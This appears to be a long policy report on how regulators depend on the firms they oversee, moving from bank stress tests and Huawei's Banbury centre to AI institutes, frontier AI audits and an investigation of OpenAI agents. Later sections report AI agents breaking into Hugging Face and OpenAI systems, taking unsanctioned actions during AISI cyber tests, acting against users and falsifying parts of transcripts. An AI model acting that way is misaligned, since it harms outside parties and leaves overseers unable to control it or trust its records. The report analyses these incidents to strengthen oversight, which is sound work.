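A supervisor can also build its own model. In early 2009 the Federal Reserve and other American regulators tested whether the 19 largest banks could survive a deeper recession. The banks estimated their own losses, and supervisors adjusted the estimates and found that ten banks needed $75 billion more capital between them. In its later annual tests, the Federal Reserve collected detailed data on loans and securities from the banks and ran its own models on the data. As at the FDA, the firm supplies the data and the regulator does its own analysis. Since 2020 the test results have helped to set each large bank's capital requirement.

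Banks complained that they could not predict or challenge the results of Federal Reserve models they were not allowed to see in full, and their trade associations sued in December 2024. In April 2025 the Federal Reserve proposed averaging two years' results to make the requirements steadier. In October it proposed publishing its models and scenarios and taking comments before using them. In February 2026 it decided to keep the existing requirements until 2027 while it considered the responses.

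The banks have a fair point, since outsiders may find mistakes in a published model. There is also a legal precedent: in the 1937 Ohio Bell case, the Supreme Court refused to let a commission rely on figures the company could not examine. But a bank that knows the model can buy assets whose risks the model underestimates. Michael Barr, a governor of the Federal Reserve and its former head of supervision, opposed the October proposal, partly because he expected it to weaken the tests.

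An earlier published test gives his side some support. In 2001 the regulator of Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, the two companies that guarantee a large share of American mortgages, issued its stress test as a detailed regulation. Scott Frame, Kristopher Gerardi and Paul Willen (2015), in *The Failure of Supervisory Stress Testing*, found that the regulator left the model unchanged while mortgage lending changed, and that its scenario for house prices was too mild. Both companies met the requirement in mid-2008, and the government took them over that September. Publication alone didn't cause this, since the regulator could have updated the model, but each update would have required a formal process. The Federal Reserve would face something similar if it took comments on every important change.

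A supervisor with its own model can still test for the wrong danger. Silicon Valley Bank failed in March 2023 after rising interest rates cut the value of its bonds and depositors rushed to withdraw their money. The bank had grown too recently to be included in the Federal Reserve's annual test, and even if it had been included, the main scenario in 2022 assumed very low interest rates. Supervisors had noticed several of the bank's weaknesses but were slow to make it fix them.

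In October 2025 the Federal Reserve told staff that it would cut the supervision division at its Washington headquarters by about 30%, to roughly 350 people, by the end of 2026. Most bank examiners work for the regional Reserve Banks, so this isn't a 30% cut in examiners.

### Private laboratories for radio devices

In telecoms, the American government leaves most of the testing to others. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) sets limits on the radio waves that a phone or router may emit. For many devices, the manufacturer pays an accredited laboratory to measure these emissions and a private certification body to judge the results. For some simpler devices, the manufacturer can declare compliance itself.

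In telecoms, the manufacturer chooses and pays the people who check its product, as factories in Gujarat once did. This is less dangerous in telecoms because anyone with the right equipment can buy the same phone in a shop and measure it again. Certification bodies also have to retest a sample of the products they have approved. Most failures would do limited harm, such as interfering with a neighbour's signal.

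In May 2025 the FCC voted to stop recognising test laboratories owned or controlled by governments it regards as foreign adversaries. It estimated that laboratories in China tested about 75% of the electronics sold in the United States. In September it began proceedings against several laboratories with links to the Chinese state because of who owned them, not because it doubted their technical competence.

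### Huawei employees and Huawei code

Checking that a telephone network is secure is much harder than measuring radio waves, because a flaw could be anywhere in millions of lines of software. British operators began to use equipment from Huawei, a Chinese company, in the 2000s. In 2010 Huawei opened the Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre (HCSEC) in Banbury, where engineers with British security clearance searched its products for weaknesses. Huawei employed the engineers and paid for the centre. The centre belonged to a company whose indirect parent was Huawei, according to the HCSEC Oversight Board's *Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre Oversight Board Annual Report* (2021).

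Parliament's Intelligence and Security Committee said in 2013 that the centre's staff should work for GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency. The government left them on Huawei's payroll but in 2014 set up an oversight board led by a senior GCHQ official. GCHQ's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) later set the centre's technical work and reviewed its competence, while the accountants Ernst & Young audited its independence from Huawei's headquarters. Ernst & Young had no major concerns in their 2020 audit, according to Digital Watch's *UK Huawei Oversight Board issues annual report*.

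The HCSEC Oversight Board concluded in its *Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre Oversight Board 2016 Annual Report* (2016) that the centre had provided assurance that any risks to national security were "sufficiently mitigated". Two years later, in its *Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre Oversight Board 2017 Annual Report*, which covers 2017–18, it could offer "only limited assurance". The centre had done the work the NCSC required, and the board became less confident because of what that work uncovered.

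The engineers could not be sure they were examining the right software. Programmers write source code, which a computer converts into the files that run on the equipment. The centre could not reliably reproduce the files in British networks from the source code Huawei had supplied, so finding no faults in the code proved little about the network. Professor Bairstow had faced a similar problem when he checked R101.

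The engineers also found poor workmanship. In one product they counted 70 complete copies of OpenSSL, a common encryption library, in four different versions, so an engineer could easily fix a flaw in one copy and leave it in another. Li and Soo reported in the South China Morning Post that the board did not attribute the defects to interference by the Chinese state. Converge Digest reported that by 2020 the centre had found a flaw of "national significance", and the board had seen nothing to make it confident that Huawei could carry out its promised improvements.

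Huawei paid the centre's engineers, who spent years producing findings that embarrassed the company. They had no product to deliver, whereas Boeing also needed its authorised employees to help get an aircraft certified on time. The NCSC decided what the engineers should examine and checked their competence, and the board published its conclusions every year. This is a single case, and nobody knows what the engineers missed, but it suggests that an employee's tasks and supervision can matter as much as who pays them.

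The HCSEC Oversight Board could not make Huawei write better software, and its *Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre Oversight Board 2020 Annual Report* (2020) noted that the board had no direct say in the company's wider strategy. Inspecting current code also could not show what Huawei might put in a later update, or what the Chinese government might order it to do. In July 2020 Britain banned operators from buying new Huawei 5G equipment after the end of that year and told them to remove what they had by the end of 2027. The main reason the government gave was American sanctions, which would force Huawei to replace many of its chips with new ones that the NCSC did not think it could vouch for.

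### Expertise and failure in each sector

The table lists what each regulator still needs from the firms, or from people those firms pay, and a case where the arrangement failed or fell short.

| Sector | Source of expertise | Type of dependence | Known failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear power | State inspectors, the regulator's own codes and, in Britain, operators who understand their contractors' work | Data from operators and fuel makers | Davis-Besse: the NRC delayed an inspection and acid nearly ate through the reactor lid |
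| Medicines | FDA statisticians, doctors and inspectors | Trials that the company designs and pays for, and industry fees | Aduhelm: the FDA approved it against the advice of its statistician and outside advisers |
| Banks' risk models | The banks' own analysts, with supervisors approving the models | The firm's own estimates | German banks' models understated the risk of default |
| Bank stress tests | Supervisors' economists and models | Data from the banks | Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac met an outdated requirement weeks before the government took them over |
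| Radio devices | Private laboratories and certification bodies | Checkers chosen and paid by the manufacturer | The FCC had recognised laboratories that it later judged a security risk |
| Huawei equipment | Huawei employees with security clearance, under a government-led board | Staff on the firm's payroll and source code from the firm | Engineers could not match the code they inspected to the software in use |

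## How much can public AI institutes check for themselves?

Huawei paid the engineers who checked its equipment for Britain, but Britain has hired its own people to check frontier AI. Its AI Security Institute (AISI), founded in 2023, tests the most capable models from companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, often before public release. The United States has a much smaller body in the Commerce Department, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, renamed CAISSI in autumn 2026). In the European Union, the European Commission's AI Office enforces the AI Act on companies that make general-purpose models.

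AISI has the technical staff to test a model but cannot make a company hand one over. The AI Office can demand access but probably has fewer staff able to use it. CAISI has little money and no permanent head, but it can work with government laboratories that have information about weapons that no AI company is allowed to have.

### Staff, budgets and pay

The AI Security Institute (AISI) had just over 30 researchers in May 2024, according to its *Fourth progress report*. By spring 2026 it had more than 100 technical staff, according to the annual report of DSIT, the science and technology department that ran AISI until the government moved it to the Office for the Prime Minister and Cabinet in July.

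The budget figures come from journalists. A Bloomberg column of September 2026, republished by Mint, puts AISI's annual budget at about £66 million and its American counterpart's at $10 million. Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting to the White House* (2026) also gives $10 million for the American body and reports that this is about one-eighth of the British budget. That implies a British budget of roughly $80 million, or £60 million, which is close to Bloomberg's figure. AFP's *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks* reports that the British government promised AISI another £120 million in October. If that money covers three years, it adds £40 million a year and takes AISI's annual budget above £100 million.

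| | AISI (UK) | CAISI (US) | AI Office (EU) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff | Over 100 technical | "Tiny", according to the Associated Press | Over 125 in 2025, including lawyers and administrators |
| Money | About £66 million a year before the new funding | $10 million a year | About €9 million offered to outside contractors for technical help in 2025 |
| Access to models | By agreement | By agreement | Can demand it and fine a company that refuses |

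Stein and colleagues estimated in 2024 that auditing frontier AI might take a public body hundreds of staff. AISI is at the bottom of that range, and far below the 1,800 or so people who audit aviation for the American government. But it also has fewer products to examine. DSIT counts more than 30 models tested. If AISI had an average of 65 technical staff over two years, and they did nothing else, that comes to

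65 × 2 ÷ 30 ≈ 4.3 person-years per model.

The true figure is lower, because many of them do research that isn't about any one model. AISI still seems less badly outnumbered than the 24 FAA engineers who oversaw Boeing's unit of 1,500.

AISI pays well for a public body. According to an advertisement copied by Jobs Radar, most offers fall between £65,000 and £145,000, plus a generous pension. The top of that range is about $195,000, close to the maximum on the ordinary American federal pay scale. According to The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026), many of AISI's staff turned down pay packages worth millions of dollars. Someone who gives up $2 million a year for $195,000 takes a pay cut of about 90%. So a public body can recruit some people despite an enormous pay gap if they think the work matters enough, but finding the next 400 may be much harder.

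Many of these people come from the companies that the AI Security Institute (AISI) tests. AISI lists leaders who have worked at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, GCHQ and the University of Oxford. One of them, Jade Leung, led OpenAI's governance team. She became AISI's vice-chair in September 2026, according to the Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026). Mint also names Anthropic as a former employer, and says that AISI staff privately share the worries of people who have quit the labs over safety.

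People who took a large pay cut to test models seem unlikely to go easy on the industry. But the patent office study gives some reason for caution, because it found that examiners favoured firms that might hire them next. Patent examiners can choose among many law firms, while specialists in frontier models have only a handful of likely employers, and AISI tests models from nearly all of them. Nobody has yet measured whether the prospect of working for these companies affects AISI's findings. Former lab staff could also share the labs' ideas about which dangers are worth testing for.

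### Tests of new models

The AI Security Institute (AISI) mostly tests what a model can do. Its free software, Inspect, sets a model a task, lets it use tools such as a web browser or a command line, records what it does and scores the result. Companies and other institutes can use Inspect too, and in June 2026 AISI released more of the software behind its evaluations. This helps outsiders check its methods, at least on models they can access.

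In April 2026 AISI published its tests of Claude Mythos Preview, a model that Anthropic had kept from general release because it was so good at hacking. AISI had built a simulated company network. Taking it over required 32 steps, which AISI estimated would take a human expert about 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to complete all 32 steps. It did so in three of its ten attempts, and completed 22 steps on average.

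Anthropic had to supply the model, but AISI designed the network, set the task and scored the results. Anthropic therefore couldn't choose an easy test, as a firm that submits only its own results can. But the network had no defenders trying to stop the attack, and the model wasn't penalized for setting off alarms, so the test doesn't show that it could break into a well-guarded company. The sample was also small. The model succeeded in three of ten attempts, which is consistent with a true success rate anywhere from about 7% to 65%. Those three successes do show that the model could complete the task, which was the more important question.

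In September AISI also tested GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's most powerful model, before its public release, according to a Cabinet Office spokesperson quoted in AJ Bell's *UK PM acknowledges AI "risks" as Anthropic expert warns of catastrophe*.

An evaluator may need the developer's help as well as access to the model. Developers can put filters around a model to block dangerous requests, and if the model is closed, only the developer can turn them off. A test with the filters on might miss what the model would do if they failed. Without the developer's help, an evaluator would have to find a way around the filters first, and might conclude that the model is harmless when the filters are blocking the dangerous requests.

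The AI Security Institute (AISI) needs much less help with open-weight models, because their developers publish the weights, the numbers that determine how a model responds, for anyone to download. AISI compared the hacking skills of open and closed models and found that two recent Chinese open models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, were about as good as the leading closed models of four to seven months earlier. For most of 2025 the gap had been six to ten months. No single company would have been a good source for this comparison, since each has a reason to make its own models look good.

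Testing AI models can itself be dangerous. In August AISI disclosed that models from OpenAI and Anthropic had taken unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations during its own cyber tests, according to MLex's *OpenAI, Anthropic incident prompts UK evaluation overhaul as AI risk shifts* (2026). AISI's containment had failed, as the companies' own had that summer, and AISI changed its procedures afterwards. A railway inspector's mistake could also cause an accident, but an AI model, unlike a train, can act on its own to get outside the limits of a test. An AI institute therefore has to be good at containing models as well as measuring them.

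Ministers say the tests make models safer. According to an answer in Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), AISI's findings lead to "tangible changes" before models are deployed. DSIT's minister also told Parliament in March that AISI had found many vulnerabilities. Both claims are plausible, but outsiders can't check either very well. In another answer in the same source, the minister declined to give a "running commentary" on which models AISI tests, so the public may never find out if a company refuses access to one.

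### What these tests leave out

The Star reports that AISI's researchers don't receive information about how companies train the leading models. This limits what they can conclude from a test score. A model may do well on a problem because it remembers a similar one from training, then do badly on a new one. A company could also have trained a model to behave well in situations that look like tests. Evaluators can write new problems and vary the setting, but they would learn more from the training records.

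Much of the risk may also arise before an outside test begins. Companies use new models internally, often to write the software for the next model. In a letter to the prime minister dated 29 November 2026, AISI said that this was speeding up development and that AI might eventually build better AI with no human involvement, though it called this highly uncertain. A test a few weeks before public release comes too late to catch problems that arose during months of internal use. The prime minister, Andy Burnham, told MPs that independent experts might be embedded in the labs (transcript in Byrne, 2026, *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham*). They would be in a similar position to the resident inspectors at American nuclear plants.

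An evaluator also cannot learn from a model's answers whether someone could steal its weights. That depends on the security of the company's computers, buildings and staff, which would have to be inspected directly. The think tank CSET argues that the most advanced American models are vulnerable to theft by China, and that protecting them from a foreign government could take years. Governments have plenty of people who know how to secure secrets, but they would need the company's permission to inspect, and so far it can refuse.

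Rare behaviour is hard to find even with full access to a model. In an afternoon, an evaluator can spot behaviour that occurs in a third of runs. But a popular model could go through 10,000 similar tasks in a morning, so behaviour that occurs once in 10,000 runs matters too. To be 95% confident that a behaviour is rarer than that, the evaluator needs about 30,000 runs in which it never occurs. If each run of a long task costs $10 in computing, testing for one kind of misbehaviour in one setting costs $300,000, and a company might offer access for only a few weeks.

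AISI's tests of specific skills are therefore much stronger evidence than any general verdict that a model is safe. AISI doesn't claim otherwise. Its November letter said that current safety techniques have "significant limitations" and that no reliable evidence shows they will be adequate for much more capable systems, according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*. Nobody in the companies seems to have that evidence either, so this isn't the usual information asymmetry, and hiring more of their engineers would not by itself fix it.

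### What governments know about weapons

The state knows far more about nuclear weapons than the firms do. If a model gives a detailed answer about how to build one, a company's staff may be unable to tell whether the answer is dangerous or nonsense, because the correct answer is secret. If they guess wrong, they either release something harmful or block students from learning ordinary physics.

Officials with security clearance can compare a model's answers with classified information. CSET describes two American examples. CAISI and the national laboratories have used classified data to test models for chemical and biological risks. The National Nuclear Security Administration, which maintains the country's nuclear weapons, tests Anthropic's models for nuclear and radiological risks.

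The nuclear agency also passed on some of what it knew without giving away secrets. In 2025 its experts gave Anthropic a list of signs that distinguish a worrying conversation about nuclear technology from a harmless one. Anthropic could hardly have written a good list by itself. It used the list to write several hundred artificial conversations and build a filter. In a preliminary test, the filter caught about 95% of the worrying conversations and flagged none of the harmless ones. It probably does less well in practice, because real conversations are more varied than the artificial ones.

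This advantage covers only weapons that governments have built or studied and a few related subjects, such as the methods of foreign spies. Government laboratories have no secret archive on whether an AI model will deceive its users. Biology falls in between, since much of the relevant knowledge is in universities and published papers.

Secrecy also makes it harder to question the government's judgement. A company that lost a contract or a launch date over a classified test would have much the same complaint as Ohio Bell had in 1937. Amos Toh of the Brennan Center for Justice, a legal research group, told the Associated Press that treating model safety as a national security matter pushes aside risks to consumers, privacy and civil rights. Classified knowledge is a good reason to keep the weapons tests secret, but it does not justify withholding the results of other tests.

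### Asking for access and demanding it

AISI gets its access through agreements, which DSIT says are in place with the major frontier developers. According to Hansard's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a minister told the House of Lords in June that AISI was one of only a handful of organisations to have both Mythos and Fable, another Anthropic model, before release. Companies have good reasons to cooperate, since AISI finds faults they want to fix and its approval has some value to them. But they can stop whenever those reasons weaken, for instance if a rival is about to launch and AISI wants another month.

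*Guardrails for growth* (2026), published in November by MPs on the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, lists ten gaps in British law. Among them are that there is no independent verification of safety claims, no compulsory incident reporting, no power to stop a release and no statutory power to get access. The committee heard that companies use different safety thresholds and decide for themselves whether their models meet them, according to the Society for Computers & Law's *House of Commons Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security Bill*.

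The MPs want a separate regulator to hold the new powers, with AISI supplying technical evidence. One good reason to separate them is that a company will tell AISI more about a fault if AISI can't fine it for having one. The Bureau of Standards kept out of rate disputes in the 1920s for a similar reason. But a regulator without its own specialists would depend on AISI to tell it when to act, much as Air Marshal Dowding depended on the head of the airship programme. AISI would at least be a better adviser than he was, since it doesn't build models. In September the AI minister, Narayan (2026), told the committee that he was keeping "the full range of potential interventions under consideration".

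The EU already has such powers. Companies that make general-purpose models have had duties under the AI Act since August 2025, and the Commission has been able to enforce them since 2 August 2026. It can proceed as follows:

1. The Commission asks the company for documents or other information. The request has to state its purpose and what the Commission wants, and set a deadline. The AI Office may hold a structured discussion with the company first.
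2. If the answer isn't enough to judge whether the company is complying, the Commission can evaluate the model itself or appoint independent experts to do so. It can also do this to investigate a serious risk, for example after a warning from its panel of independent scientists.
3. For an evaluation, it can demand access to the model, including its source code.
4. It can then require the company to reduce the risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model.

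A company that refuses access or gives misleading information faces a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of €20 billion, the maximum fine is €600 million.

The first step is limited because a firm under orders tends to answer only the question it was asked, as Coglianese and colleagues described. Someone who doesn't know how a lab trains models may ask for the wrong records. So the EU still needs technical staff like AISI's, and its legal powers may increase that need. The AI Office has some technical staff of its own, and in 2025 it offered contractors about €9 million to help it assess dangers such as cyberattacks and loss of control. But the best-qualified contractors may also want work from the companies, a conflict of interest common among consultants. Satariano and Kang report in *As AI accelerates, governments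 are increasingly being left behind* that enforcement of the AI Act as a whole has been delayed, so it is too early to say how well these powers work.

### Is public capacity keeping up?

The British government rates its own capacity highly. The Cabinet Office spokesperson quoted by AJ Bell called AISI the world's "best-funded, best-resourced security institute". AISI has tripled its technical staff in about two years, and the October Budget added to its funding. The industry agrees with much of this. In *Budget Bytes* (2026), the trade body techUK says it had lobbied for the extra money and calls AISI a genuine source of technical expertise. This praise suggests that companies find AISI's work competent, but it is weak evidence that AISI is tough, because an industry might also praise a tester with no power over it.

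Others think that governments are falling behind. At a panel reported in Broadband Breakfast's *A Looming ‘Tokenocracy’ Threatens Regulators Ability to Govern AI* (2026), the law professor Kevin Frazier worried about the cost of testing and said that only people with enough computing power can do the research needed to hold the labs accountable. The outside researchers who investigated OpenAI's rogue agents in the summer used $400,000 of credits from OpenAI.

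AISI has more computing power available than most researchers. The British government promised it priority access to Isambard-AI, a supercomputer in Bristol with more than 5,000 advanced chips. That is enough for many experiments, including on open-weight models, but leading developers have hundreds of thousands of chips. However many chips the tester owns, a closed model normally runs on the developer's machines, so the developer may be able to watch the test.

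Britain's new AI Biosecurity Lab will depend on companies even more openly. The government is putting in £100 million, and OpenAI and Anthropic will provide up to £200 million in credits for the wider programme, according to Eastern Eye's *UK to spend £100m on AI biosecurity lab amid rising threat concerns*. The credits cost the companies less than their face value. The lab's job is to detect biological threats, not to audit its donors. The arrangement would be much more worrying if AISI relied on similar donations, because a company could then make a test smaller by giving fewer credits.

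Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist, told the Associated Press that there is no standard way to test AI agents, which carry out long tasks by themselves. If an agent books the right flight, a test that checks only the booking will pass it, even if the agent did something reckless along the way. To catch that, an evaluator has to read through the agent's steps, and a single long run can produce thousands of them. Another AI model can do some of the reading, but then somebody has to check that model.

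The pessimists' strongest case is the United States. CAISI's director lost his job within days of getting it in April 2026. His replacement resigned after a few months, and the head of CAISI's parent institute has been filling in. CAISI also stopped publishing its reports, and in August Congress began asking why. In October CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* reported a plan to move three senior CAISI officials to the White House. The Associated Press later said that staff had been asked to report there informally. Critics fear that officials will soften findings to please the industry or the president. Supporters reply that being closer to the president could bring CAISI more influence and perhaps more money. Both could happen, but if an institute can't publish its findings, outsiders can't tell whether anyone has softened them.

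AISI is also secretive. According to The Star, it shares much of its research only with certain government agencies and companies, and its staff sign strict confidentiality agreements. Some of this secrecy is sensible, because publishing a weakness before the company fixes it can help attackers. But that doesn't explain AISI's slow reply to MPs. In September the Business and Trade Committee complained that it had waited almost two months for AISI to confirm a meeting, which it said it needed to gather evidence for an inquiry into AI, business and the future of the workforce, and that AISI then offered a date when MPs were away.

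On the evidence so far, Britain can check a company's claims about what a model can do, and it is getting better at it. It is much further from being able to check a company's claim that it has a risk under control, because that depends on training, security and internal use. More money will help with checking capabilities, but checking risk controls also requires access, which the British government has so far only requested. On 30 November Burnham called for independent checks on developers and offered them AISI's services, according to the Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026). WSOC-TV's *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026) reports that on the same day Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced the company's own decision to delay the next stage of its latest model by six weeks to make it safer.

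### What is a model worth?

Governments have put much less effort into appraising AI companies' assets than into testing their models. No government is publicly known to have appraised a frontier developer's models for a loan, a tax or a purchase. The closest cases involve chips, data centres and smaller companies, and in each, officials avoided a difficult appraisal.

Loudoun County in Virginia, which has the world's largest cluster of data centres, taxes the computers inside them. The owner declares what the equipment cost and when it was bought, and the county values it at a percentage of that cost that falls on a fixed schedule as the equipment ages. If the percentage were 50% in the first year and 10% by the fifth, chips that cost $1 billion would count as $500 million at first and $100 million later, regardless of their resale value.

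This is close to what Brandeis wanted for utilities, and an accountant can check it against invoices. But it has the same weakness when a firm doesn't buy its equipment from an outside seller. Google designs many of its own AI chips, so it has no ordinary purchase price for them, just as New York Telephone had none for its Western Electric equipment.

In August 2025, the American government bought a stake of about 10% in the chipmaker Intel for $8.9 billion, or $20.47 a share. Because Intel was publicly traded, officials could negotiate from its market price without sending engineers to value its factories.

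Britain's Sovereign AI Unit invests public money in British AI companies, most of which have no share price. DSIT says the unit has up to £500 million, and Professional Security's *Budget comments* (2026) reports that the October Budget added £140 million for it. Its chair, James Wise, is a partner at a venture capital firm, so the government is relying on the expertise of people who value start-ups for a living. That seems reasonable when the state takes a small stake alongside private investors who are risking their own money on the same terms. It would be less reassuring if the state were buying from those investors. The Budget also promised tests that strategic data centres must meet, but these concern a centre's contribution to the economy and its neighbours, not its value.

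A frontier model would be harder to value than any of these. Original cost is the easiest figure to check, since a company has bills for chips, electricity and salaries, though it would have to decide how much of the cost of failed experiments to include. Reproduction cost could be far lower within a year, because better chips and methods make it cheaper to train an equally good model. AISI's comparison suggests how quickly a model can lose its lead. If a free model can match a frontier model's hacking skills four to seven months later, a buyer who wanted only those skills would not pay much for the frontier model after that. An appraiser could use this comparison, even though AISI made it for another purpose.

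The stock market might soon provide another figure. AJ Bell reported in September that Anthropic's planned share sale could value the company at $2 trillion. But that price would be circular, like the price of a regulated telephone company's securities, because it would depend partly on what investors expected governments to allow. If Parliament gave a regulator the power to prohibit a model's release, as the MPs recommend, the model's value would depend on how investors expected the regulator to use that power.

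## Can private auditors supply what governments lack in AI?

Public institutes can test what AI models do, but they mostly cannot see how companies train the models, protect them from theft or use them internally. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) propose that third-party auditors (private or non-profit bodies separate from the developer) should examine these areas. The auditors would verify developers' claims about safety and security and compare their practices with relevant standards. They would need a lot of confidential information to do this, but at the end of 2025 most outside testers had no more access to a model than an ordinary customer.

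Some of the proposal's 48 authors work for METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, which already assess models for leading developers. The organisations' experience makes the proposal more practical, but they would also benefit from more demand for audits.

### What the auditors would examine

Brundage and colleagues want audits to cover four risks: deliberate misuse of a model, behaviour that nobody intended, theft of models or data, and social harms such as emotional dependence on a chatbot. They think auditors should examine the whole company, because an auditor can be right about one model and wrong about the risk the company poses. They describe four ways this could happen:

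- The company has many models, and the auditor examines the best-behaved one.
- The company loosens a filter or gives the model a new tool after the audit. Boeing did something similar when it extended MCAS to low speeds without updating the safety documents it had given the FAA.
- Each part is safe alone, but the combination isn't. A model that refuses harmful requests in a chat may still cause harm when it works through a long task with other software.
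- The public product is secure, but the computers that store the model's weights are not.

An auditor would therefore look at computing hardware and management as well as models. Suppose a company's chips could have done 100 units of computing in a year, and its records account for only 80. The other 20 might reflect idle time or poor bookkeeping, but they might also reflect a training run the company didn't disclose.

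The proposal defines four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which indicate how far readers can rely on an audit. The cost figures are the proposal's own loose estimates.

| Level | Duration | What the auditor sees | What the auditor could still miss | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Weeks to a few months | Several versions of a model, with filters on and off, and selected documents | Differences between the documents and actual practice | $300,000–$600,000 |
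| AAL-2 | Months at least | Some of the model's internals, test logs, incident records and staff from several departments | Hidden training runs and skilled fraud | $1 million or more |
| AAL-3 | Several years | All models, training data and major decisions as the company makes them | Very sophisticated deception | Several million dollars a year |
| AAL-4 | Continuous | All of this, plus tamper-evident records, surprise inspections and tests of the hardware | Methods of evasion that nobody has thought of | Several million dollars a year |

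Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as a minimum for all frontier developers and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading ones. In January 2026 they thought AAL-3 was very difficult at best and AAL-4 was not yet feasible.

METR's October 2025 review of an Anthropic report on sabotage by AI models has been counted among the first AAL-1 audits. METR read the full report and a draft of Anthropic's internal review, sent written questions and interviewed key employees. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* describes a 2026 review in which it also saw five passages that Anthropic had removed from the public version, and got answers to more than two dozen questions. A reviewer with this material can find a weak argument, but still has to trust the company for many of the facts.

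An AAL-2 auditor would take less on trust, rerunning a sample of the company's own tests and checking that the model under examination is the one customers use. Huawei's engineers in Banbury could not reliably complete the equivalent of that second check, even after years of work.

### Why not leave it to governments?

Brundage and colleagues doubt that most governments can hire and keep enough specialists, or adapt quickly enough to new kinds of model. They also don't want one institution to have too much power over AI, and governments will already write the rules, enforce them and make decisions about national security. They would rather have somebody else do the audits, while governments set minimum standards, accredit auditors and punish negligent ones. They base this arrangement on the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which Congress created to inspect American accounting firms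 after the energy company Enron collapsed.

Their worry about power has some basis. In June 2026 the US Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic suspend access to its newest models. *Regulating AI Well Requires Paying Down Our Regulatory Debt* (Ramzanali and Lenhart, 2026) reports that officials lifted this restriction, and a limit on OpenAI's next model, within weeks, after informal negotiations. If the same officials had been the only auditors, outsiders would have struggled to tell whether the models had become safer or the companies had negotiated well.

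Khan (2026) makes the opposing case in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, which examines a framework for federal law that OpenAI published in June. OpenAI proposed that CAISI, the American public AI institute, evaluate models before release, and that large developers also hire an independent auditor every year. Khan points out that these audits require a new industry of private assessors. Because there are only about five frontier developers, she argues, the government could assess them faster and more independently. The government lacks access to the models, the latest methods and the developers' talent, but she thinks it could acquire all three.

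Other industries give her some support. Stein and colleagues found that public bodies tend to do more of the auditing in critical industries with few firms. Five equal firms would score

5 × 20² = 2,000

on their measure of concentration, which is higher than nuclear power's 1,500. Money isn't a decisive objection either. Five AAL-2 audits at $1 million each would cost $5 million a year, half of CAISI's budget but a trivial sum for the federal government.

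The best evidence that private auditors can supply what governments lack is what METR has already persuaded companies to share. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part in a pilot study of the risks from AI agents they used internally. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports that they provided their most capable internal models and extensive confidential information, and that METR documented 44 incidents in which agents deliberately acted against their users' intentions. Like AISI, METR can't fine anyone, which may encourage companies to be open. But these companies were willing to share, so the study doesn't show what an auditor could get from a reluctant one.

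Private auditing also wouldn't create more experts. Krywko's *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* describes a shortage of qualified people. In it, Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited about 30 AI companies, argues that an audit team needs someone to match every role in the development team. A private auditor can avoid government pay scales, but it has to recruit from the same small group as AISI and the developers.

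### Six days at OpenAI

In July 2026 AI agents at OpenAI broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts open-source AI models. OpenAI then let three outsiders study the agents' behaviour: Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR, and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research. Both organisations are non-profits that work on AI safety. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes how the three worked.

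On 29 July they agreed with OpenAI on seven questions, including which models took part, what instructions the agents had and whether the agents hid their actions. Six were close to questions METR had suggested in public the day before. OpenAI added the other, on whether the test the agents were taking had contributed to their behaviour. It also limited the investigation to events between 26 June and 13 July.

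The agreement did not cover how training had produced the behaviour, whether OpenAI's safeguards worked, or whether its repairs were adequate. It also did not cover the agents' later intrusion into OpenAI's own systems. The Indian Express' *After OpenAI’s bots went rogue, watchdogs were kept on a short leash* quotes Redwood's chief executive, Buck Shlegeris, who thought this intrusion was probably more important for judging how serious the incident was.

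OpenAI at first invited the investigators for two days and gave them about 285 transcripts, which it had picked by searching for signs of the break-in. They pointed out gaps, and OpenAI asked them back twice, for a total of six days. By the end they had about 1,300 transcripts and more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents had sent each other. They could read the logs only in OpenAI's offices. They also questioned nine of its researchers. Cotra told the newspaper that their view of the incident had "changed in big ways" over the six days. The investigation would have been considerably worse if it had ended after two days, as planned.

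METR tested whether the transcripts were complete. It drew 100 of the agents' messages at random and looked in the transcripts for the action that had produced each one. It concluded that the agents in its transcripts had written well over 95% of the messages. But OpenAI had supplied the copy of the messages that METR sampled, so the test could not reveal messages missing from that copy, just as checking wagons picked from a railway's inventory cannot reveal wagons missing from the inventory. METR knew that the agents had also communicated elsewhere, though it believed this was a small share of the total.

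The investigators could not verify several other things:

- They could not run the main model involved. OpenAI had locked it away and said its own researchers couldn't use it either.
- They could not search OpenAI's systems themselves and had to request each set of data.
- The agents had falsified small parts of about 7% of the transcripts. METR found no successful large-scale tampering but could not rule it out.
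- They did not check OpenAI's account of the incident, which they had not seen before publication. In its *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, OpenAI says it hired outside advisers, including the security company CrowdStrike, to validate its key findings.

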